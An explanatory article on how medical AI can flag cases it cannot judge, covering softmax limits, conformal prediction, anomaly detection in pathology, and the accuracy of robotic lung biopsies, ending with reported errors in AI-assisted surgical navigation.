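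Doctors diagnose this lymphoma by testing the fluid, not from the mammogram. Ultrasound can show the fluid, and a doctor can draw some off with a needle. The laboratory then looks for abnormal cells and tests them for CD30, a protein that these lymphoma cells carry. Someone has to think of the disease and order that test, so the referral should give the date of the operation and the type of implant.

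### What human readers miss, and what else they can use

Dermatologists also struggled with the unfamiliar images in the ISIC competition. Combalia and colleagues showed 18 of them a sample of the test images. The dermatologists recognised 26% of the unfamiliar ones as belonging to none of the eight conditions, compared with 6% for the average algorithm. The best software did better than the dermatologists on familiar conditions. The top three algorithms identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70% for the dermatologists.

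Performance also varies widely between doctors. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* pooled nine studies and found that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a sensitivity of 78.6%, with individual results from 41.8% to 96.6%. In breast screening, *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* re-examined earlier mammograms of 207 women with cancer. In 67 of the women, reviewers saw at least a slight sign that the original reader had missed, and software correctly marked 27 of these. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes a study of three-dimensional mammograms in which an algorithm found about a third of the interval cancers.

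The dermatologists in the ISIC comparison had only a picture, without most of the information a doctor would normally use. In a clinic, a patient can say that a lump has doubled in size within six weeks, which should worry a doctor even if the lump looks like a cyst. The doctor can also feel whether it is hard, check the nearby lymph nodes and look at the rest of the skin. Software can use some of this information too. DERM takes the patient's history into account, and adding age, sex and the position of the lesion raised the average accuracy in the ISIC competition from 50% to 56%, although those three facts are a small part of what a patient can tell a doctor.

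A doctor who does not recognise a lesion can also remove it and send it to a laboratory. Earnshaw and colleagues followed 1,230 lesions assessed by DERM at a hospital in north-west England, 353 of which had a biopsy and a usable AI result. DERM classified 95.3% of the cancers as suspicious, while the dermatologists put cancer first on their list of possible diagnoses for 88.5%. But the dermatologists took a biopsy of all these lesions, so the patients whose cancer they had not put first still got the right diagnosis.

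DERM's high sensitivity came with a specificity of only 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. It identified the exact condition in 28.6% of cases, and the dermatologists did so in 61.6%. Both sensitivities are probably overestimates, because they count only biopsied lesions.

The hospital also had a dermatologist check the images whenever DERM's output was to discharge a patient. This check led to four cancers being found among lesions DERM had classified as benign, one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The dermatologist also worked from images, without the patient present, but could ask for an appointment when something seemed odd. Screening radiologists are in a similar position. They rarely examine the woman themselves, and have to recall her before anyone can feel the lump, ask about an implant or take a sample.

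## Making a system flag the cases it cannot judge

Diagnostic software can pass a case to a human only if its developers have given it a rule for abstaining. The rule needs a numerical measure of how well a case fits what the software learned, and the probability that most classifiers report is a poor one.

### Why a classifier always picks a known diagnosis

A neural network that chooses between several diagnoses first computes a raw number for each one. The softmax formula then turns the raw numbers, here called z₁, z₂ and z₃, into probabilities:

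probability of diagnosis 1 = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The formulas for the other two diagnoses have the same denominator, so the three probabilities always add up to 1 and leave nothing for a disease that is not on the list. Researchers call this closed-set classification.

Take an invented skin classifier with three diagnoses. One patient has basal cell carcinoma, which is on the list, and another has Merkel cell carcinoma, which is not:

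| | Raw number, basal cell patient | Probability | Raw number, Merkel cell patient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 9 | 93.6% | 1 | 93.6% |
| Melanoma | 6 | 4.7% | −2 | 4.7% |
| Benign mole | 5 | 1.7% | −3 | 1.7% |

The Merkel cell carcinoma gets much lower raw numbers, which suggests that it resembles none of the three diagnoses. But softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, and those differences are the same for both patients, so both get the same percentages. A clinic that accepted every answer above 90% would accept both.

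Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, measured how often this happens with real tissue. They trained a classifier to tell the two most common types of lung cancer apart and chose a probability cut-off that let 95% of lung cancer slides through. When they tested it on pancreatic cancer slides, 79% also passed. Using the highest raw number instead of the highest probability would solve the problem in the invented example, but in this test it only reduced the share to 78%.

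Developers can add a "none of these" category, but they need training images that represent everything else a clinic might see, and the 2019 skin competition showed how hard that is.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a list of the diagnoses that remain plausible. It works with any classifier and needs no retraining. The version below treats each diagnosis separately:

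1. Set aside cases with confirmed diagnoses that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a strangeness score (papers call it a "nonconformity score"). A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. For a new patient, try each diagnosis in turn. Compute the strangeness score as if that diagnosis were correct, and count how many of the n calibration cases with the same diagnosis are at least as strange. Call this count k.
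4. Compute the p-value, (k + 1)/(n + 1), and drop the diagnosis if the p-value is no higher than the chosen error level.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 benign and 99 cancerous calibration biopsies and chooses an error level of 5%. The network gives a new biopsy a 55% probability of being benign and a 45% probability of being cancerous. Labelled benign, the biopsy therefore has a strangeness score of 0.45, and only 2 of the 99 benign calibration biopsies score at least that high. Labelled cancerous, it has a score of 0.55, and none of the 99 cancerous calibration biopsies score that high.

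p-value for benign = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03

p-value for cancer = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01

Both are below 0.05, so the method rejects both diagnoses. The list is empty, and the case goes to a pathologist.

The added 1 in the formula counts the new biopsy itself. If it is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration biopsies, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by strangeness. The method wrongly rejects "benign" only if the new biopsy is among the five strangest, which happens 5% of the time.

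A stricter error level does not always mean more caution about a particular patient. The same biopsy gives three different results:

| Error level | Benign (p = 0.03) | Cancer (p = 0.01) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Drop | Drop | Flag, because neither diagnosis fits |
| 2% | Keep | Drop | "Benign" |
| 0.5% | Keep | Keep | Flag, because both remain possible |

At an error level of 2%, the laboratory would get a definite answer about a biopsy that looks unusual for either diagnosis. It should therefore test its known difficult cases at several error levels before choosing one.

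If the strangeness score comes from softmax probabilities, the method also has the same weakness as softmax. The Merkel cell carcinoma above gets a strangeness score of only 0.064 when tested as a basal cell carcinoma. If 20 of 99 real basal cell carcinomas score at least that high, the p-value is 0.21, and the wrong diagnosis stays on the list. Melanoma and mole would probably drop out, so the clinic would again get a single confident but wrong answer.

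Some versions cannot return an empty list. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* that "adaptive prediction sets" always contain at least one diagnosis, because they start with the most probable one and add others until the total probability passes a threshold. They tested three versions on cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya and found that the lists were better at showing ambiguity than at detecting unfamiliar images. The lists often did not match the labels that four experts had given the same images, and sometimes included diagnoses that none of the experts had chosen. A buyer should ask which version a product uses and whether it can reject every diagnosis.

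### A test on prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) added conformal prediction to software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. They used 6,951 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial to train the network and 837 to calibrate the conformal predictor. They then compared the software with and without conformal prediction on two sets of biopsies. The first came from the same trial, laboratory and scanners, and the second contained unusual tissue, namely rare forms of prostate cancer and harmless changes that look like cancer.

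| | Familiar tissue (794 biopsies) | Atypical tissue (179 biopsies) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Correct definite answers | 618 (78%) | 33 (18%) |

On atypical tissue, the software flagged about 3.5 biopsies for each error it avoided, which seems worthwhile. On familiar tissue, it flagged about 13 for each error avoided. This comparison treats the flagged biopsies as free of errors, although a pathologist may also get some of them wrong.

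The 2% error rate on atypical tissue is misleadingly low because the denominator includes the flagged biopsies. The software gave a definite answer for only 36 of the atypical biopsies, and 3 of those answers (8%) were wrong. It answered "benign" once, and that biopsy contained cancer. Of the 108 harmless look-alikes, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer. A pathologist using this system could rely fairly well on a definite "cancer" but would have no reason to trust a definite "benign" for unusual tissue.

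Every flag in both sets came from a list that contained both diagnoses, and no list was empty, even for the most unusual tissue. The software flagged these cases because they looked ambiguous, so a rare tumour that closely resembled ordinary benign tissue could still have gone unflagged.

The researchers chose an error level of 0.1%, which is too strict for a calibration set of this size. With 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, the standard p-value formula, (k + 1)/(n + 1), never gives a value below 0.002, so the software would have had to flag everything. Olsson and colleagues describe a p-value without the added 1, so the software rules out a diagnosis if the new biopsy is stranger than every calibration biopsy with that diagnosis. By chance alone, this would wrongly reject about one benign biopsy in 472 and one cancer in 367, an error rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. The single error among 354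 cancers in the familiar set is consistent with that rate. With the standard formula, a laboratory needs at least 19 calibration cases per diagnosis for an error level of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, and few rare cancers will ever provide 999 cases.

A list of several diagnoses can still be useful. When Olsson and colleagues had the software grade the cancers, lists with more than one grade typically contained only two. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) also reports useful lists for several cancer classification tasks. They contained the correct label for 79.7% of the samples that the classifier alone had got wrong. For one breast cancer, the three labels on the list showed that the tumour's HER2 status was uncertain, which would prompt further laboratory tests before treatment.

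### Which errors the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee limits how often the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, but it does not set a minimum accuracy for answers that name a single diagnosis. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) show this with a simple case in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. A system with two possible diagnoses could meet a 90% guarantee by listing both for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%, which would make every single-diagnosis answer wrong.

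Mehrtens and colleagues cite the prostate study as an example of relying on single-diagnosis lists in this way. Their objection makes little difference on familiar biopsies, where 618 of 619 definite answers were correct. It matters much more when the software flags most cases, as it did with the atypical tissue. They recommend selective classification, in which developers use calibration cases to find a probability cut-off above which answers reach a required accuracy. The cut-off includes a statistical margin for chance. This method controls the accuracy of the definite answers, which is what a clinician cares about, but it still depends on the network's own probabilities.

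The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases, so it can fail under dataset shift. When Olsson and colleagues trained their system on images from one scanner and tested it on images of different biopsies from another scanner, the error rate exceeded the chosen level at every setting. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three clinics, and the guarantee failed at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it.

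Those 1,000 images were small squares from only 50 slides, so they represent far fewer than 1,000 patients. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* explains that the same problem arises with repeated recordings of one person's cough, and that the guarantee holds for patients only if each patient counts once. The prostate calibration set also has this problem, because its 837 biopsies came from 123 men. If one man's biopsies resemble each other, the set contains less information than 837 biopsies from different men would.

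A change in how common each disease is can break the guarantee even if the images stay the same. In a test on skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues met their overall target, but the correct diagnosis was on the list more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for melanomas. The same system would miss its target at a clinic with a higher proportion of melanomas. Calibrating each diagnosis separately, as Olsson and colleagues did, protects against a change in disease frequency alone, but it does not protect patient groups that are rare in the calibration set, such as people with dark skin at a clinic where most patients are white.

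The guarantee does not cover a patient whose disease is not on the list. No selection from the known diagnoses can contain the right one, so the only safe result is to flag the case.

Conformal prediction can still help to detect a shift across a batch of slides. Olsson and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the predictions on new slides with those on the calibration set. They estimated that 49 slides were enough to reveal a change of scanner, and that 10 and 12 were enough for two hospitals where both the laboratory and the scanner differed. A subtler change would take more slides, but a laboratory could easily run this check before it starts using a new scanner.

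### Learning what common tissue looks like

Conformal prediction compares a new case with each known diagnosis, whereas anomaly detection measures how far the case departs from common tissue, without trying to name the disease. *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024) applied anomaly detection to stomach and colon biopsies. In its data, ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 rarer diseases made up the rest. Even colon cancer was among the rarer findings, because most routine biopsies show something harmless.

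The best method, outlier exposure, makes up for the shortage of rare cases by using tissue from other organs. The researchers cut slides with common stomach findings into small squares and trained a network to distinguish them from squares of prostate, kidney, liver and other tissue. To do this well, the network has to learn in detail what common stomach findings look like, so a rare stomach disease tends to get a high anomaly score even though the network has never seen it. A slide's score is the average score of its most anomalous 10% of squares. The researchers trained a separate network for the colon in the same way.

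The comparison images have to resemble the target tissue. When Dippel and colleagues used everyday photographs, the network quickly learned to separate them from tissue, but it did no better than guessing at recognising abnormal squares of colon tissue (an AUC of 0.51). With tissue from other organs, the AUC for whole slides was 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon. Cancers had the highest scores of all the disease groups, which is encouraging because the network had seen no cancers in training.

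A threshold on the anomaly score determines how many biopsies a pathologist could skip:

| Rarer diseases flagged | Stomach biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared | Colon, without two hard-to-see conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The two conditions in the last column are pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that pathologists usually need a special stain to see. Leaving them out is reasonable if the purpose is to find cancer. Frederick Klauschen, a pathologist and one of the researchers, says in the University of Munich (LMU) press release *AI in medicine* (2024) that software could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. The stomach figures support that estimate, but the colon figures come close to it only when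 these two conditions are left out.

The software could still miss diseases despite the row for 100%, because each organ had only 100 slides with rarer diseases. Even a perfect result on that many slides is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing these slides, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

The age of the slides may also have affected the results. The slides with common findings all dated from 2020 and 2021, while 74 of the 200 slides with rarer diseases came from an archive that went back to 2000, so the network might have picked up signs of age as well as disease. A test on slides from Munich, all from 2020 to 2023 and digitised with a different scanner, largely removes this worry for the stomach, where the AUC was 0.945 without retraining. For the colon, the AUC fell to 0.859. The Munich test included only 28 stomach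 slides with rarer diseases, and the researchers had left out slides with conspicuous tears, which a working laboratory would have to deal with.

Some diseases also lack a clear border with common tissue. Benign growths in the colon, called adenomas, can gradually develop into cancer, and small squares from neighbouring stages look much alike. Dippel and colleagues removed the low-grade adenomas from the training data so that the network would not learn to treat early signs of cancer as ordinary.

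### Comparing a slide with examples

Kahya and colleagues developed a newer detector, ZIO, for laboratories with very few examples. It uses a foundation model trained on slides together with text, so it can turn both into comparable lists of numbers. For each known diagnosis, ZIO averages the list for the diagnosis's name with the list for one example slide. It then compares a new slide with each average and flags the slide if even the best match falls below a cut-off.

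In the lung cancer test, ZIO reduced the share of pancreatic cancers that passed as familiar from 79% to 19%, again with a cut-off that accepted 95% of lung cancers. It also outperformed 40 other detectors on average. Rare lung cancers, such as small-cell carcinoma, are the unfamiliar cases that matter most to a lung clinic, and ZIO was weakest on them. Its AUC was 0.87, compared with more than 0.97 on harmless lung conditions. The next best method had an AUC of 0.80 on the rare cancers.

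The result depends heavily on the example slide and the foundation model. Kahya and colleagues repeated each test with 30 random choices of example slides, and the 19% figure had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. In one collection of colon cancers, 6% passed as lung cancer with a foundation model that analysed whole slides, but 80% did with one that analysed small patches. All of this work used stored slides from public collections, so it cannot show how pathologists would respond to the flags.

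### Choosing a method

These figures come from different tissues and tests, so they do not rank the methods, but they give an idea of what each one costs:

| | Unfamiliar cases missed | Extra work on familiar cases | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on softmax probability | 79% of pancreatic cancers passed as lung cancer | 5% flagged | Confirmed familiar cases to set the cut-off |
| Conformal prediction | 3 wrong answers on 179 atypical biopsies | 22% flagged | At least 99 cases per diagnosis for a 1% error level, and new ones after a shift |
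| Anomaly detection, stomach | 5% of rarer diseases | 27% flagged | About 100 slides of common findings, plus tissue from other organs |
| ZIO | 19% of pancreatic cancers passed as lung cancer | 5% flagged | One slide per diagnosis, plus familiar cases to set the cut-off |

For rare cancers, the evidence for anomaly detection is stronger, because Dippel and colleagues tested it on dozens of diseases absent from the network's training data. Conformal prediction is better suited to borderline cases between known diagnoses, such as harmless changes that look like prostate cancer. A laboratory could use both, with an anomaly detector to screen out unusual slides and conformal prediction for the rest. Dippel and colleagues propose combining their detector with a classifier for common findings. Using both anomaly detection and conformal prediction would, however, produce more flags and more work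 than using either alone.

The threshold should depend on what happens to cases that the software does not flag. If a laboratory received 1,000 stomach biopsies a month, 100 of them with rarer diseases, the software would clear about 326 at the strictest threshold in the Berlin data and miss none of the diseases. A threshold with 95% sensitivity would clear about 330 more, but would miss a rarer disease in five patients a month. That may be acceptable if a pathologist still reads every slide and uses the score only to decide which to read first.

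Before relying on any of these methods, a hospital can run confirmed rare cases from its own archive through the system and count how many get a definite but wrong answer. Even if the system flags all of 30 archived cases, it could still miss up to about one in ten rare cases. The hospital should also run the system in the background on several weeks of ordinary cases to see how many flags its pathologists would have to handle.

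## Checking that a robot has reached the tumour before trusting its biopsy

If neither software nor a radiologist can tell whether a spot in the lung is cancer, a doctor may use a needle to take a sample for the laboratory. A report of "normal lung" does not rule out cancer if the needle missed the spot.

Many of these spots, called nodules, lie far out in the lung, where the airways are too narrow for an ordinary bronchoscope, the flexible tube that doctors pass down the windpipe. Robotic bronchoscopes use a motor-driven catheter to get closer. Intuitive (2025), which makes one such robot, the Ion, reported that more than 900 were in hospitals in ten countries by June 2025.

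### Who does what during the procedure

Kanchustambham (2026), in *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions*, reviews the three robots that the FDA has cleared, and *Advanced Imaging for Robotic Bronchoscopy* explains how the planning works. With Ion, a biopsy goes roughly like this:

1. Planning scan. The patient, awake, takes a full breath and holds it during a CT scan. Software can detect small airways more easily when the lungs are full.
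2. Route. Planning software builds a three-dimensional map of the airways, outlines the nodule and computes paths to it.
3. Registration. Once the patient is asleep and on a ventilator, the system lines up the map with the real airways, so that the catheter's position appears on the map.
4. Steering. The physician drives the catheter along the route. An optical fibre in its wall measures its shape hundreds of times per second.
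5. Confirmation. The physician checks for the nodule with a tiny ultrasound probe, X-rays or both.
6. Sampling. A needle, forceps or a freezing probe goes through the catheter and removes tissue.
7. Pathology. In some hospitals a specialist looks at the first cells while the patient is still asleep. The full laboratory report comes later.

The software does the mapping and route planning, and the motors hold the catheter steady. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), the physician commands every insertion, retraction and bend with a hand controller, and Ion "does not make a diagnosis". The physician must still decide whether the needle is in the right place.

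### Why the map no longer fits

The lungs hold much less air during the procedure than they did during the planning scan. Revelo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Additional Accuracy Gained by Cone Beam CT in Shape-Sensing Robotic Bronchoscopy*, cite a trial in which nodules moved by an average of 17.6 mm between a full breath in and a full breath out, and by up to 60 mm in the lower lobes. Anaesthesia also makes parts of the lung collapse. About five minutes into the procedure, Revelo and colleagues already saw some collapse in 47 of 98 patients.

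This matters more because the nodule and the nearby airways may not move together. The resulting CT-to-body divergence is typically 5 to 15 mm, according to Kanchustambham, while an older review, *Advances in Diagnostic Bronchoscopy*, gives an average of 13 to 22 mm. If a round nodule 15 mm wide has moved 10 mm from its place on the map, a needle that arrives exactly at the planned centre is 2.5 mm outside the nodule, even though the screen shows it at the nodule's centre. *Robotic bronchoscopy in early lung cancer* points out that the robot's steadiness doesn't help, because it only holds the catheter at the planned target.

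Revelo and colleagues measured how often the robot's needle misses the nodule. They steered the robot to 102 nodules with a median width of 15.5 mm, extended the needle, and only then took a three-dimensional image. The needle was in the centre of 27 nodules, at the edge of 27 and outside 30. In most of the rest, it was between the centre and the edge. A needle near the edge often collects enough cells for a diagnosis, so the 30 complete misses are the main concern.

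The physicians had also looked for each nodule with ultrasound before using the needle. Ultrasound can mislead because collapsed lung or blood may look like a nodule, but a missing signal is a useful warning. *Robotic Bronchoscopy*, a review of the three systems, reports that the share of biopsies giving a diagnosis drops from about 85% to 38% when ultrasound shows nothing at the supposed target.

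The team can reduce the divergence by keeping the lungs well inflated and working quickly. In *Cone-beam computed tomography-guided shape-sensing robotic bronchoscopy vs. electromagnetic navigation bronchoscopy*, Abdelghani, Espinoza and colleagues describe sampling the nodule before the lymph nodes. The reverse order gives the lung more time to collapse before the team reaches the nodule.

### Taking a new image with the needle in place

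A cone-beam CT scanner is an X-ray machine on a C-shaped arm that turns around the patient on the operating table. The team pauses the patient's breathing for the five to eight seconds of the scan, and a computer builds a three-dimensional image from the X-rays. The image shows where both the needle and the nodule are at the time of the scan, so this check doesn't depend on the old map.

If the needle is off target, software can outline the nodule's current position on the live X-ray picture. The physician then moves the catheter and scans again. For an error of 9 mm, Revelo and colleagues would shift the catheter by about three times its width. Their first correction brought the needle closer to the centre in 46 of 75 nodules, and a second did so in 17 of 29. The average improvement was about 4 mm each time. The physician makes the correction by hand and it doesn't always work, so it needs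 checking too.

Tomosynthesis is a simpler alternative that works with an ordinary X-ray arm, so hospitals without a cone-beam scanner may find it easier to adopt. The arm takes pictures from different angles with a board of markers in view. Software uses the markers to reconstruct a three-dimensional image and updates the nodule's position on the navigation map.

Better positioning has not always led to more diagnoses. Kanchustambham cites a study by Bashour in which the tool was inside the nodule in 34.3% of cases before cone-beam CT and in 98.6% after imaging and repositioning. But in a 2026 study of another robot, Monarch, 70.9% of biopsies gave a diagnosis without cone-beam CT and 71.7% with it, while the median radiation dose was about 40 times as high with it. That study looked back at old records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

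The sampling tool may explain part of this. FROSTBITE-2, a randomised trial not limited to robotic procedures, compared a freezing probe with forceps. Among patients with a lung nodule or mass, the probe produced a diagnosis in 83.2% and forceps in 70.1%. A biopsy can also succeed when the tool is beside the nodule. In the robotic group of Abdelghani and colleagues, the last image showed the tool in this position in 18 cases, and the totals imply that at least six of these still led to a diagnosis.

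Cone-beam CT would help clinicians interpret a negative result even if it did not increase the number of diagnoses. A negative sample is some evidence against cancer if the scan showed the needle inside the nodule, but hardly any if the needle was outside it.

### Is it the robot or the imaging?

EMJ's *ERS 2025* reports that researchers in Zurich randomly assigned 78 patients, with a median nodule size of just 11 mm, to either robotic bronchoscopy with cone-beam CT or conventional bronchoscopy with an ultra-thin scope and flat X-ray images. The robotic procedure gave a diagnosis in 84.6% of patients and the conventional one in 23.1%. When patients left undiagnosed by the conventional procedure then had the robotic one, it gave a diagnosis in 93% of them.

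The robotic group had a robot and a three-dimensional image, and the other group had neither, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the robot. A third group, with cone-beam CT and a hand-steered scope, would have helped to separate their effects. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and as of September 2026 the results were available only as a conference abstract without peer review, according to Kanchustambham.

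Other studies compared the robot with electromagnetic navigation, an older method that uses a magnetic field to track a hand-steered catheter on a similar map. *Robotic versus Electromagnetic Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions* (2025) reports the randomised RELIANT trial of 411 patients. *Shape-sensing robotic-assisted versus electromagnetic navigation bronchoscopy for peripheral pulmonary lesions*, by Patel, Athipatla and colleagues, compares the two methods in patients of a single doctor in Texas.

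| Study | Robotic group | Comparison group | Successful biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Cone-beam CT | Ultra-thin scope, flat X-rays | 84.6% against 23.1% |
| RELIANT | Robot, map not updated from cone-beam CT | Electromagnetic navigation, map corrected by tomosynthesis | 77.8% against 75.5% |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | Cone-beam CT | Electromagnetic navigation, cone-beam CT | 89% against 66% |
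| Patel and colleagues | Flat X-rays, ultrasound | Electromagnetic navigation, flat X-rays, ultrasound | 64% against 64% |

RELIANT found hardly any difference between the robot and the older method, although the older method had the advantage of a corrected map. Abdelghani and colleagues found better results with the robot, even though the nodules in the robotic group were smaller. But their hospital used the older method until May 2022 and the robot afterwards, so the staff may have become more skilled. Patel and colleagues also compared different periods, and their robotic group had smaller nodules too. The robot may well help with small nodules, but no randomised trial discussed here shows that benefit separately from the effect of the imaging.

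### What counts as a diagnosis

The percentages in the table are diagnostic yields, the share of procedures that succeed. Researchers define success differently. RELIANT counted a biopsy as successful if it contained tissue from the nodule. In 2024 two American medical societies recommended a strict definition, under which the sample itself must establish cancer or a specific benign disease, such as an infection. "Intermediate" definitions also count some vague findings, such as inflammation, if the nodule later proves harmless.

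Follow-up can therefore raise the yield of a biopsy long after the procedure. In each row below, both figures come from the same study:

| | Sample alone | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| Ost and colleagues | 74.1% | 77.5% |
| Revelo and colleagues | 70% | 73% |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | 89.2% | 94.6% |

The first row comes from Mayo Clinic's *Robotic-assisted bronchoscopy study of more than 2,000 lung lesions* and HealthDay's *Shape-Sensing Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy Safe for Identifying Lung Cancer* (2026). *The PRECIsE Study* (Ost, Folch and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at six centres for two years after robotic biopsies done without cone-beam CT.

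The gap can be much wider when comparing different studies. Kanchustambham cites pooled yields of 69.6% under the strict definition and about 84% to 87% under intermediate ones. A patient who asks how likely the biopsy is to give an answer should hear the strict figure, because the follow-up results aren't available when the laboratory report arrives.

Yield also differs from sensitivity, which counts only patients with cancer. If the needle goes straight into a harmless scar, the pathologist may see nothing more specific than inflammation. That lowers the strict yield, even though the biopsy missed no cancer.

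The Mayo Clinic researchers report both measures for 2,115 lung lesions in 1,904 patients, sampled at three sites between 2019 and 2024. Sensitivity for cancer was 85%. The biopsies identified 56% of the lesions as malignant and 21% as definitely benign, and the remaining 23% were nondiagnostic. Complications occurred in 2.8%.

The share of lung cancers that Mayo Clinic diagnosed at an early stage also rose, from 46% to nearly 69%. More screening could also have caused this, and without a comparison group the study cannot show how much of the rise was due to screening. HealthDay notes that several of the researchers have ties to industry.

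### How much cancer risk remains after a negative biopsy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each has a nodule with a 60% probability of being cancer. The biopsy has a sensitivity of 85% and never reports cancer where there is none. It finds 510 of the 600 cancers and misses 90. The 400 patients without cancer also get a negative result, so 90 of the 490 negative results, or about 18%, are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since a likelihood ratio of 0.15 reduces the odds of cancer from 1.5 to 0.225, which is a probability of about 18%.

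The result depends on the initial probability and on whether the needle reached the nodule. The last column below assumes a sensitivity of 40%, an invented figure for a biopsy in which the needle probably missed:

| Probability of cancer before the biopsy | After a negative result, 85% sensitivity | After a negative result, 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 20% |
| 60% | 18% | 47% |
| 80% | 38% | 71% |

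Sensitivity varies from patient to patient too. Ost and colleagues measured an overall sensitivity of 81.3%. It was lower for nodules that were small, in the lower lobes or only partly solid, and lower in women and in patients with a higher body mass index. A negative result is less reassuring in these patients.

The 18% is an average over two very different kinds of negative result. Suppose the pathologist finds a specific benign disease in 200 of the 400 patients without cancer, and is right each time. The other 290 negative samples are nondiagnostic and include all 90 missed cancers, so the probability of cancer after a nondiagnostic sample is 31%.

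The Mayo Clinic figures suggest an even higher risk. Biopsy found cancer in 56% of lesions. If those were 85% of all the cancers, biopsy missed cancer in about another 10% of lesions. If all the missed cancers were among the 23% of lesions with nondiagnostic samples, roughly four in ten of those lesions were cancers. This rough estimate assumes that the 85% sensitivity covers all the lesions and that every specific benign diagnosis was correct. Still, telling a patient with a nondiagnostic sample in a letter that the biopsy "found no cancer" would be dangerously reassuring.

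### What to do after a nondiagnostic sample

Patel and colleagues classified three findings as nondiagnostic: normal lung or airway, nonspecific inflammation, and abnormal cells that are not enough to diagnose cancer. After such a result, the physician should first look at the images from the procedure. If they show the needle outside the nodule, or if nobody took a three-dimensional image, the needle may have missed the nodule. If the needle was clearly inside, the physician and pathologist can discuss whether the finding explains what the CT scan shows.

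The best time to discover that the needle has missed the tumour is while the patient is still asleep. If a specialist in the room checks the first cells and sees only normal lung, the physician can take another image, move the catheter and try again. This quick check can confirm that the needle has collected abnormal tissue, but a normal first sample does not rule out cancer.

After the procedure, the choice depends mainly on how likely cancer still is:

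- The physician can repeat the bronchoscopy, preferably with three-dimensional imaging if the first attempt lacked it, or with a different sampling tool.
- A radiologist can pass a needle through the chest wall under CT guidance. This works well for nodules near the surface but more often causes a collapsed lung. In VERITAS, a randomised trial of navigated bronchoscopy in general, that happened to 28.3% of patients after needle biopsy and 3.3% after bronchoscopy. Diagnostic accuracy after 12 months was similar, at 73.6% and 79.0%.
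- A surgeon can remove the nodule, which may be the best option if cancer is very likely and the patient is fit for an operation.
- The team can wait and repeat the CT scan if cancer is unlikely or a diagnosis would not change the treatment. The patient needs a date for that scan and someone responsible for checking that it happens.

Patients sometimes need more than one procedure. In the robotic group of Patel and colleagues, 65 patients turned out to have cancer, of whom 55 needed one procedure for a final diagnosis, eight needed two and two needed three. Some of the extra procedures may have been done to collect more tissue for choosing a treatment.

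Abdelghani and colleagues sensibly accepted a vague benign finding as correct only if a repeat biopsy or later imaging supported it, and they followed patients for 12 months. They counted a biopsy as a missed cancer if the patient dropped out before anyone could confirm that the nodule was harmless.

### Reported errors in AI-guided navigation

In October 2025 Intuitive announced that Ion would use AI to correct CT-to-body divergence during the procedure. The software compares live images with the plan and adjusts the view along the route. The company planned a limited launch first, then a wider US launch in 2026. Intuitive gave no accuracy figures in the announcement and described the system's information as "guidance only".

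The FDA's clearance summary from the previous month appears to cover the same release, since it includes tomosynthesis and changes to the navigation view. It describes software, bench and animal tests, and does not mention AI. Hospitals therefore have no published error rate for the correction, though this does not show that it fails. A camera inside an airway cannot see a nodule behind the airway wall, so matching the camera's view to the map would not prove that the needle is in the nodule.

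Reports describe errors in AI-assisted navigation elsewhere in the body. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before TruDi's makers added AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. These include injuries to at least 10 people, most of which allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location.

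These reports do not establish that AI caused the injuries. They can be incomplete, several can describe the same incident, and their number may rise just because more surgeons use the device. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and the courts had not decided either case when Reuters published its investigation. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

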